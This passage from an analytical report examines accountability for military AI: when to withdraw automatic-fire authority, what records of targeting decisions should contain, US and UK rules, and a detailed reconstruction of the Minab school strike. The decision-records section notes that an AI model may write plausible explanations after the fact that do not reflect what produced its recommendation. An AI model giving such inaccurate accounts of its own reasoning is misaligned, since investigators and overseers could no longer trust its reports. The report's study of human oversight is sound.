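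| The unit loses its wider picture | The battery that shot down the Tornado | Allow automatic fire only at the clearest threats |
| Friendly or civilian traffic increases | Jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea | Suspend automatic fire along their route |
| Operators are unsure of the mode, or of what an order will trigger | The F/A-18 shootdown | Suspend automatic fire until everyone can explain both |
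| The system misclassifies something or has a near miss | Patriot tests and the 1991 war | Remove that type of target and investigate |
| The machine acts faster than operators can stop it | The port example | Shrink the area or the list of targets |

The commander who gave the permission can withdraw it, and so can any superior. The investigation of the *Gettysburg* found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the ship from firing at the other jet. If even the most junior person on watch can suspend the system, as at the port, it is sensible to let very few people restart it.

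An enemy can exploit that arrangement by provoking false alarms until a nervous sailor turns the defence off. A partial stop reduces the danger. The sailor could return the system to requiring approval for each shot, which keeps the defence working, and a more senior officer could decide within minutes whether to restore automatic mode.

Withdrawal usually comes late because the people with authority don't hear about the warning signs. The *Gettysburg*'s faults were not properly reported up the chain of command. Each fault on its own may have looked tolerable to a busy crew. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group, so its crew had little practice working with the carrier's aircraft. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the group.

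Success also makes it harder to withdraw a system's authority to act automatically. After 1991, an officer who wanted to restrict Patriot's automatic mode would have had to argue against its apparent success. Near misses are the best evidence available before a disaster, but a unit under attack has good reason to be grateful that nothing happened and carry on.

Commanders can also withdraw too much authority. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to give that approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for Patriot to intercept.

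The commander at the port should therefore arrange a substitute for the automatic system before the first night, such as patrol boats whose crews have practised stopping attack boats without it. An officer who knows that pressing stop will leave the quay undefended may wait too long to press it.

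## Recording the decision

A strike on the road to the besieged town has hit a lorry full of farm workers. When an investigator opens the case eight months later, the captain who approved the strike has moved to another post and remembers only a long night with dozens of recommendations. The supplier has updated the vehicle-finding program three times since the strike. Unless somebody wrote the decision down, the investigator will have to rely on the captain's memory and a program that no longer behaves as it did that night.

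### What an investigator needs

The investigator would first want to know who approved the program for this operation and under what authority, because a captain who acted within a valid delegation is in a different position from one who had none. The record should also state the commander's intent and limits. If the commander had ordered the staff to stop using the program once refugees appeared, the strike may have broken that order whatever the lorry was carrying. Test results, especially any from snow, would show what the commander could have known about the program's errors.

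For the strike itself, the investigator needs the model's version and settings. Engineers can rerun the night's video through that version only if somebody archived the model, a step that is easy to overlook when a contractor hosts it or when the government orders a replacement, as it did with Claude in Maven. The investigator also needs the recommendation as the captain saw it, with its confidence score and its sources, since two sources that seemed to agree may both be reports of the same drone video.

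A record of legal advice should include the question as well as the answer, because a lawyer who said "lawful" may have had a different target in mind, such as a lorry carrying shells. The record should also show who dealt with each warning and how. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the captain considered the warning or never received it, as seems to have happened with an analyst's note before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

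The commander's or captain's reasons are the hardest part of a decision to recover later. One specific sentence is often enough to record them, such as "Second camera shows a gun under the tarpaulin", which an investigator can check against the video. "Target valid, strike proportionate" would fit any file, and it is a bad sign if every file contains it.

### The authorisation, the target file and the machine's log

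These facts belong in three different records, which people often confuse.

| | Authorisation to use the system | File on a target | Machine's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Why did the commander allow this system here, and within what limits? | Why was this object a lawful target, and why attack it? | What did the system receive, display and do, and what did people press? |
| Who makes it | The commander and staff, before use | Analysts, lawyers and the approving officer, before the strike | The software, during use |
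| What it leaves out | Whether a particular strike was justified | Whether the system suited the conditions | Why anyone acted as they did |

Confusing these records can hide a missing decision. A headquarters that has to justify a strike might present the document that approved the software, which has no bearing on the decision to strike the lorry. A log with thousands of entries can also make a target file look adequate when it contains only one line of reasoning.

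On the road, all three records should exist. At the port, the defensive system stops boats without further approval, so nobody compiles a file on each boat. The authorisation therefore has to contain the reasoning that would otherwise go in the target files, and the log may be the only record of an individual attack.

### A sample authorisation for the port

The port commander's authorisation might look like this. The test results are invented, like the port.

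| Entry | First day |
|---|---|
| System | Harbour defence system, software version 4.2, installed two days ago |
| Authority | The port commander, under a written delegation from regional headquarters. Nobody junior may renew this permission |
| Purpose | Keep food and fuel moving through the port so that the region gets through the winter |
| Limits | Harbour zone only. Uncrewed boats only. An officer approves any action near a civilian vessel or in the shipping channel. No new action if the link fails. Expires at 06.00 tomorrow |
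| Evidence of fitness | 200 simulated nights with version 4.2. On nine of them the system mistook a crewed fishing boat for an uncrewed one, eight times in fog |
| Legal advice | Asked whether automatic action is lawful within these limits. Yes in clear weather. The legal adviser objects to it in fog |
| Warnings and answers | Fog: an officer approves every action until it lifts. Operators too slow to stop a first mistake: the commander has moved the zone's edge away from the fishing ground |
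| Reasons | Attack boats may come faster than officers can approve each action, and patrol boats cannot cover the whole harbour mouth. The commander accepts that an attack boat is more likely to get through in fog |
| Suspension | Anyone on watch may suspend automatic action. Only the commander may restore it |

The nine mistakes are the most useful entry. "Tested and approved" would have been shorter and true, but it would have left out that the commander knew about the fog and acted on it. It would also have left out the one mistake in clear weather, a risk the commander accepted.

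The record can also help an investigator tell an unforeseen danger from one that somebody knew about and ignored. If the system fires on a boat carrying families on the fourth night, the investigator will find nothing in the authorisation about crowded, unlit boats. That suggests the staff never thought of them, which may still be a serious failure. If the commander renews the permission on the fifth morning without mentioning the families, it will be much harder to argue that nobody could have known. Each renewal should therefore include a line on what has changed since the day before.

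### American rules and the defence bill

American target files must connect the target with the commander's purpose, according to the May 2016 manual described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016). Under the manual, staff can validate something as a target only if its function for the enemy is tied to the commander's objectives and it meets the requirements of the law of war. For example, a terrorist network is an adversary, while a front company that ships weapons for it could be a target.

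By this standard, "enemy vehicle, high confidence" isn't enough for the lorry's file. Somebody must explain what the lorry does for the enemy and why stopping it would help open the road. This is a good safeguard against long machine-made lists, since software can usually recognise an object more easily than it can identify its function. A later edition has probably replaced the 2016 manual, and the Pentagon revised its main targeting doctrine in April 2026, so the current wording may differ.

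It is less clear what remains of the American procedures on civilian harm. The Pentagon issued a department-wide instruction on assessing and responding to it in December 2023, but in 2025 began cutting back the offices doing this work. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from June 2026, would establish a civilian-harm office by law and have it coordinate investigations.

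Kelly's bill would also require military AI to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to let reviewers check, after an attack, whether people had been able to exercise responsibility over the use of force. The requirement includes other AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it would probably apply to the program on the road, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. But it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a supplier might argue that keeping full records on a small drone is impracticable.

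The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version requires records of the data and logic used to select targets. That summary does not mention operators' actions. If the clause also omits them, the records could show why the software proposed the lorry but not what the captain did next.

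The committee's bill would also create a central repository for reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill is more detailed about what people would have to report, including any case in which a system selected a target inconsistent with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. If the program kept proposing vehicles on the bridge and the captain kept rejecting them, the unit would have to report this even though the bridge was still standing. The rule works only if somebody has written down the intent clearly enough to compare it with the machine's choices.

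Kelly wants the repository to work like aviation safety reporting. In the main American scheme for pilots, NASA, not the aviation regulator, collects the reports and removes the names, because people are more willing to admit mistakes when doing so won't end their careers. But an investigator deciding who should answer for a strike needs the names. Armed forces should therefore keep incident reports, which are meant to help others learn, separate from the record of who decided what. If the same form serves both purposes, officers will probably write as little as they can.

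The House proposed a different programme, which MeriTalk says would track and fix AI problems at every stage from development to operation. The House Armed Services Committee listed it under cybersecurity, so the programme's staff might be better at handling a hacked model than a working one that officers used in the wrong place.

It is not yet clear which scheme will become law. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from that bill and the one the House passed. The final wording on records and incidents may differ from both bills.

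### British requirements under JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. For every agreed use of a system, they must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. Senior leaders must keep proportionate evidence of their decisions about ethical risk. Staff must record where data came from. A model must come with information that lets people judge its risks, and this information should include the model's known errors and weaknesses. The board of each major defence organisation must make an annual statement of assurance and support it with evidence that auditors can check.

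Some of the entries that would help an investigator most are only recommended. If the risk is major or higher, staff should record why they chose AI over an existing technology. When software advises an operator, staff should also record what other sources were available, to show how much influence the software may have had. In the case of the lorry, that could show whether the captain had any source besides the program.

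A British commander who followed all of this would probably have a good authorisation for the port. But the rulebook does not explicitly require units to keep each recommendation and approval, so the record of a particular strike could still be incomplete. Internal policies left out of the published version may fill this gap. The UK Ministry of Defence also admits that the rulebook is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

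According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI by 2025. When a system passes from its developers to a unit in the field, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

### Does an audit trail make commanders more accountable?

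Filler argues that AI can make it easier to hold commanders to account. Decisions people make under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, because fear, memory and lack of time all affect them. Software can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it rejected. Filler thinks such a record supplies the evidence for holding a person to account, but doesn't claim that the record is itself accountability.

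The *Vincennes* case supports this argument. Investigators could show that the reports of a descending aircraft were false because the ship had recorded the data from its combat system. Without the recording, they would have had to rely on the memories of a frightened crew. But they could not tell from the recording why a sailor misread a correct display.

A log is better evidence that an officer didn't think about a recommendation than that the officer did. If the captain approved the recommendation on the lorry three seconds after opening the file and never played the video, the captain didn't review it carefully. If the file was open for six minutes, the captain may have studied it or done something else. Once officers know that headquarters measures the time, some will leave files open to look thorough.

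The Cove warns that a force that checks only whether operators followed procedure will miss whether they were still thinking clearly despite the influence of the machine's recommendation. One remedy is to ask a few officers at the end of a shift why they approved or rejected a particular target, and compare their answers with the log. If an officer can't recall a reason for any of a dozen approvals, the officer probably approved those targets without one.

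Reasons written by AI create another problem, because a language model can write them as easily after the strike as before. Even if the model that made the recommendation also explains it, the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be impossible to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. That makes the American proposals to record "decision logic" hard to satisfy honestly, and a supplier could technically comply by providing a plausible explanation, whether or not it was accurate.

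A more useful record would keep the inputs, the output, the settings and the model itself. Engineers could then run the case again and change one thing at a time, for example to see whether the program would still have flagged the lorry without its tarpaulin. The system should lock the sentence giving the officer's reasons before the strike, store anything added later as a separate entry, and label any text that a machine drafted. British staff must already label documents and images made with AI.

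These faults don't defeat Filler's argument, because the record of a human decision is often worse. A captain working without software might have left only a time and a map reference in a radio log, and the captain's reasons would have been no easier to verify.

But AI also adds to what an investigator has to explain. In the older case the investigator had one captain to question, but with the program they must also understand the training data, the latest update, the threshold somebody chose and the way the screen presented the result. A log that covers only the last few seconds could leave more unexplained than the captain's radio message did, so the benefit of an audit trail depends on whether it also covers those earlier choices.

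A full record can also become a way to avoid blame. Filler worries that layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorised rather than as their own choice. An officer who has completed the file may feel no further responsibility for the strike.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Under Kelly's bill, the incident repository would follow the usual rules on classified information, and Congress would receive a classified briefing on trends at least twice a year. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a public list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy deceive it. But the farm workers' families would learn nothing from the repository, and a briefing on trends might never mention the workers' lorry.

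Even the armed forces may not have the whole record. In a coalition, the partner that supplied the model may hold its log, and a company may treat the model's workings as a trade secret. The commander should arrange access to both before using the system, since neither the partner nor the company will have much reason to share them after a mistake.

A security-cleared inspector outside the chain of command could read all three records without making them public. The inspector could then tell the families whether the force had used AI, whether it had kept to its own limits, and whether anyone had raised a warning. These answers wouldn't have to reveal how the detector works, but the force might still resist because some of the answers would be embarrassing.

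## The Minab school strike, decision by decision

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary US military finding that American forces were responsible and had used outdated data about the site.

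By mid-October the Pentagon still had not published its full investigation. Outsiders can check the satellite images, the missile fragments and the names of the dead, but most of what they know about decisions inside the US military comes from press reports citing unnamed officials.

### The number of dead

The two most careful counts of the dead are nearly the same. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its researchers looked for independent sources for each person rather than relying on a government list alone. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

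Other figures are higher. In March, before the prosecutor had finished, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 dead, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175. American senators still cited roughly 175 in July. Iranian state media have reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. But Iranian officials had earlier given 168 as the total number killed, before the prosecutor's 156 replaced it. Somebody probably mistook the old total for the number of children.

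### A base that became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from as early as 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a colourful website.

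Throughout this time, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept listing the building as part of the base. Its main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The Minab entry was not an isolated case, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were already 10 or 20 years old.

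The entry was presumably correct when analysts made it. A former senior defence official, quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, under layers of oversight. Nobody might look at it again until a commander considers a strike. The oversight therefore took place before the building's use changed.

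### The analyst's note of 2019

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times over the years, but none updated the database.

It is unclear how much a commander would have learned from the note. According to The Decoder's headline, the note identified the site as a school, but the article reports only that the analyst flagged changes. The word "school" would have been enough to get the building removed from the list, but a new fence and a second gate could mean many things.

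One of CNN's unnamed sources similarly said that another surveillance tool had detected the changes but the information did not get into the target database. This source may have been describing the same note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats the source's account.

The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the imagery cannot fully explain the strike. Someone who believed the compound was a naval base could have looked at an accurate image and taken the fence for a division within the base.

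### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that target information for Iran was badly out of date. The report relied on three unnamed sources, two of whom said the commanders did it for "expediency". Unlike the analyst's note, the warnings were built into the platform where staff develop targets.

Yuan (2026), in a Chinese-language summary for the news agency Xinhua, gives more of CNN's account. Both MIDB and MARS carried notices that staff must update Iranian entries before using them. As war approached, Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for targets. The analysts did not have time to update everything, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that could most directly threaten American forces. Information on lower-priority targets, including the site in Minab, was not updated and was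 in some cases ten years old.

It was sensible to check launchers before buildings, since a launcher may move overnight. The serious mistake was to strike targets that analysts had not yet checked. Most of those strikes could have waited, at least if the targets were fixed sites that posed no immediate danger.

If the naval base was active, the commanders had reason to check it sooner, but they still needed to check each building in the old compound before attacking it. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the campaign, later told Congress that the school was on "an active IRGC cruise missile base", according to Al-Monitor (2026). A defender of the commanders could argue that the first hours of a war are the best time to hit a naval base, before its crews disperse.

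Commanders could see from the warnings that the data were old, but apparently not that this building had become a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same notice, an officer in a hurry could not have told which of them was dangerous.

### Approval

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article based largely on unnamed sources, describes how approval normally works for a fixed site like the base. The base would have come from a list that American staff built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare older and newer satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that here.

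Staff can also carry out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

The other checks all depended on one database entry, even though they looked independent. People could have done each check honestly and still approved the school as a target. A lawyer who saw "naval base" in the file would have found a lawful target, and as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the error. Staff who thought the building was an unoccupied military facility would have expected few civilian deaths, so their estimate would not have sent the decision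 to a more senior officer.

### The strike

When news of the war reached the school that morning, the staff began sending children home. Many parents told reporters that they had 30 minutes or less between the first call and the explosion. Some of the teachers who died had stayed to get the children out.

Accounts differ on the number and timing of the missiles. Airwars records at least two, and Just Security counts three. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, put the first at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. An 11-year-old survivor remembered only a few seconds between them. But a Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second missile then hit the room. Moving the pupils and phoning their parents would probably have taken several minutes.

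Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles struck, and the interval between missiles affects whether anyone could have. If the survivors are right about the interval, nobody could have learned what the first missile had done in time to stop the second. If the doctor is right, somebody may have had a few minutes, but only if they had a live view of the site and a way to stop the missile. The decisions that mattered most for the people inside had all been made before launch.

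### AI's part in the strike

Early suspicion fell on the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled targeting platform. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in the Iran strikes.

Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike. They said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that analysts had known about for years. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also attributed the strike to human error. Semafor also argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have exposed it.

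The first part of this argument is fairly persuasive, because the false listing is much older than Maven. The second part is a guess. An AI system told to search for schools might well have found this one, but a system that took the DIA's labels as true would have repeated the error faster. Just Security raises this concern, suggesting that Maven may have "laundered" the old label into the strike plan and made it look like fresh analysis.

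The target list is also hard to separate from the software. According to the former official quoted by RSN, intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven, so the school's entry could have been there without any AI model having proposed it. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. Semafor describes a smaller role for language models, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that an AI model proposed the school as a target.

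The strongest evidence against AI comes from the military's unpublished investigation. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites a 15 October Bloomberg report that the investigators had found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Investigators who interviewed the people involved should know more than Semafor's sources did three weeks after the strike. But "overreliance" could describe several failures. Officers may have assumed that anything on the platform was up to date, or they may have accepted the software's ranking of which targets to examine first. The headquarters may also have relied on software to do work it no longer had enough people to do.

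In all of these cases people made a bad decision about how to use AI, so Bloomberg's report and Semafor's could both be right. CNN's account is harder to reconcile with theirs, because commanders who bypass an automatic warning are trusting the machine too little, at least about the warning. They may have trusted its list of targets but ignored its warning about the list.

Some lawyers think the argument about AI distracts from older failures. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) begins with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, years before Maven existed. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, replies that human error cannot be neatly separated from systems that shape how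 people process intelligence. It argues that the legal duty to verify a target should include checking that the AI system is accurate and reliable.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. In Semafor's article, he warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs", seven months before Bloomberg reported that investigators had found a similar problem.

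### The unpublished investigation

On 7 March President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting the area beside the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

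Within a week, the military had completed two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three unnamed sources told CNN's Cohen that nobody had ordered that stage as of early July, and called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

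A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had opened a separate investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. The official said this investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. The concern about independence is fair, because the DIA ran the database that contained the error. But one of the sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together, and the general could have used the DIA's analysis as evidence without letting the agency judge itself.

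The same source thought Pentagon leaders feared another embarrassment. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

The general submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM held on to it. The US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers read the interviews with the people involved in the strike. Other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran, possibly using entries just as old, and could not learn from the interviews.

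Congress kept asking about the investigation. In May Cooper said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In a letter to Hegseth and Cooper, 25 senators urged the Pentagon to finish the investigation and release its findings, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026). In July Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

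Bloomberg's October report said that the investigation had been nearly finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would stay unpublished at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has released any of it since then.

It is also unclear whether anyone has been disciplined. When reporters asked Trump whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to an NBC report republished by RSN.

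Little is known about changes to targeting since the strike. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped to connect the separate databases and have software compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. The Pentagon then announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a move in that direction. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the faults in its databases and the late replacement, a spokesperson said its analysts were thorough and did not address either problem directly.

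### Mistake, violation or crime

Few published legal assessments defend the strike as lawful. The school was a civilian building, and its position beside a base, or even inside one, did not make it a lawful target. But American doctrine accepts an attack made on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military, so the question is whether it was reasonable to rely on the old entry.

According to Just Security, it would be very hard to show that it was. The building was fixed, American forces could easily photograph it, and anyone with commercial satellite images could see that it had changed. Failing to check would break the duty to take precautions even if everyone sincerely believed the building was military. Human Rights Watch (2026) also concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

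A war crime is much harder to prove, because it generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular servicemember had a duty to check, knew or should have known about that duty, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and judged the failure to update the database worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

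CNN's report about the warnings could affect both assessments. Just Security had doubted that commanders could be held criminally responsible unless somebody had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. According to CNN's sources, the commanders received warnings about old data in general. Those warnings would help a prosecutor show that somebody neglected a duty to check, but not that anyone knew there were children in the building.

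### Decisions that could have prevented the strike

The table lists the points at which somebody could have decided differently, if the press accounts of the note and the warnings are right.

| Decision | Alternative | Would it have worked? | Did it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the entry in place after 2016 | Make entries expire unless an analyst renews them | Very probably | No |
| Keep the 2019 note in a separate tool | Copy it into the target database | Probably, if it mentioned a school or led somebody to check | Not as far as is known |
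| Bypass the warnings | Hold back every target that nobody had rechecked | Almost certainly | The warnings were automatic, but people chose to bypass them |
| Approve the target on the old entry | Order vetting with a recent image | Probably | Perhaps, if officers relied on Maven's data or ranking |
| Attack about 1,000 targets on the first day | Attack only as many as staff could check | Probably, since this site had low priority | Yes, because AI helped to make that pace possible |
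| Strike during school hours | Strike at night | It would have saved the children but not the school | No |

Holding back unchecked targets is the strongest of these alternatives because it would have worked even if nobody suspected that the building was a school. It would also have been practical. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare an old image of a fixed site with a new one, about 63 people could check a thousand sites in one eight-hour shift, and the analysts had already updated the most urgent targets. A night attack would have happened only by chance, since officers who thought the building was military had no reason to avoid school hours.

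AI contributed most clearly to the pace of the campaign. Without software that could organise strikes on a thousand targets in a day, CENTCOM might not have struck a low-priority base on the first morning, and the analysts might have reviewed it before it was struck. This is only an inference, because a large staff with a long-prepared list could also have put Minab in the opening wave.

AI could also have helped prevent the strike. Software that compared the target list with public maps would probably have flagged the school. But the databases had already flagged their information as out of date, and commanders went ahead anyway. Another flag would help only if the system kept the target off the strike list until somebody had looked at a recent image of the site and recorded what was there.

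## Who answers for the outcome

The captain approved the strike that hit the farm workers' lorry. The commander chose the program and set its limits, a supplier trained it, and officials in the capital authorised the force to use it. An investigator can use a good record to find out what each of them did, but somebody still has to decide which of them must answer for the strike, to whom, and with what consequences.

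The Pentagon's general position is that people, not the software, are accountable. An official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", as Lyngaas reports. This is correct but incomplete, because a chain of command may contain a dozen people and the statement doesn't specify what any of them would have to have done wrong to be held responsible.

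### Five forms of accountability

People use "accountability" for anything from a prison sentence to questioning by a parliamentary committee. The table separates the main forms.

| Form | What somebody must show | Who decides | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Beyond reasonable doubt, that a particular person committed, ordered or assisted a crime, or failed to stop subordinates' crimes, with the state of mind the offence requires | A court or court-martial | Prison |
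| Disciplinary | That a service member disobeyed an order or neglected a duty | A commander, or a military court in serious cases | Reprimand, fine or loss of rank |
| Administrative | That superiors have good reason to doubt someone's judgment or competence | A superior | Retraining or relief from command |
| Political | Nothing in particular | Legislators, voters or the head of government | Resignation or lost office |
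| The state's duty to repair harm | That the state's forces or officials broke international law | Governments or an international court | Compensation or an apology |

One act can lead to several of these. If the captain ignored an order to check every find against a second source, the captain could be disciplined for disobedience even if the lorry was carrying shells. The commander might lose the command without having broken any rule. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew causes a collision. The navy removes her because she should have built a crew that could sail safely without her.

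The state's duty to repair harm does not depend on finding a guilty person. A state can be responsible for what it failed to do as well as for what it did, and for the combined conduct of many people, according to a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022). *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* explains that the state's duty exists alongside individual liability. An officer can therefore still be prosecuted after the state pays compensation, and the state may still owe reparation after an officer is convicted.

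But a state owes reparation only for a breach of the law, and governments disagree about whether a malfunction can count as a breach. The United States told the UN's expert group that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure is not in itself a violation of the law of war. Switzerland argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful harm from their autonomous weapons, even if a malfunction causes it. If a software fault made the program mistake the lorry for a military vehicle, the families' claim could depend on which view prevails.

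A state can also pay without accepting that it broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but admitted no legal liability.

### Command responsibility from Yamashita to Bemba

A commander who orders a crime is directly guilty of it. Command responsibility covers a commander who gave no such order but failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the doctrine in *Command responsibility and failure to act*. Besides proving the crimes, prosecutors must show that the commander had real control over the people who committed them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps that were available.

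The best-known early case involved General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. Prosecutors listed 123 sets of crimes by his troops, including the massacre of more than 25,000 unarmed people in Batangas Province. They accused him of failing to control his men, not of ordering the atrocities. An American military commission sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, and he was hanged on 23 February 1946, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

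The US Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand. According to extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, the majority reasoned that the law could hardly protect civilians if the commander of an invading army could neglect to restrain his troops and go unpunished. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control of his troops. Justice Wiley Rutledge, in a dissent reproduced on the French history site PHDN, objected that the majority never stated whether Yamashita had to have known about the crimes.

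Murphy's objection would apply to a commander at the port who could not stop the defensive system because the enemy had jammed the link. It would be a weaker defence in that case, because the commander had chosen in advance what the system would do if it lost the link.

Later treaties dealt with Rutledge's point. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it (ICRC, *Article 86*, 1977). Article 87 adds a duty to prevent, suppress and report such breaches. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has broader wording and covers a military commander who "should have known". Britain and Australia have joined the Rome Statute, but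 the United States and Israel have not.

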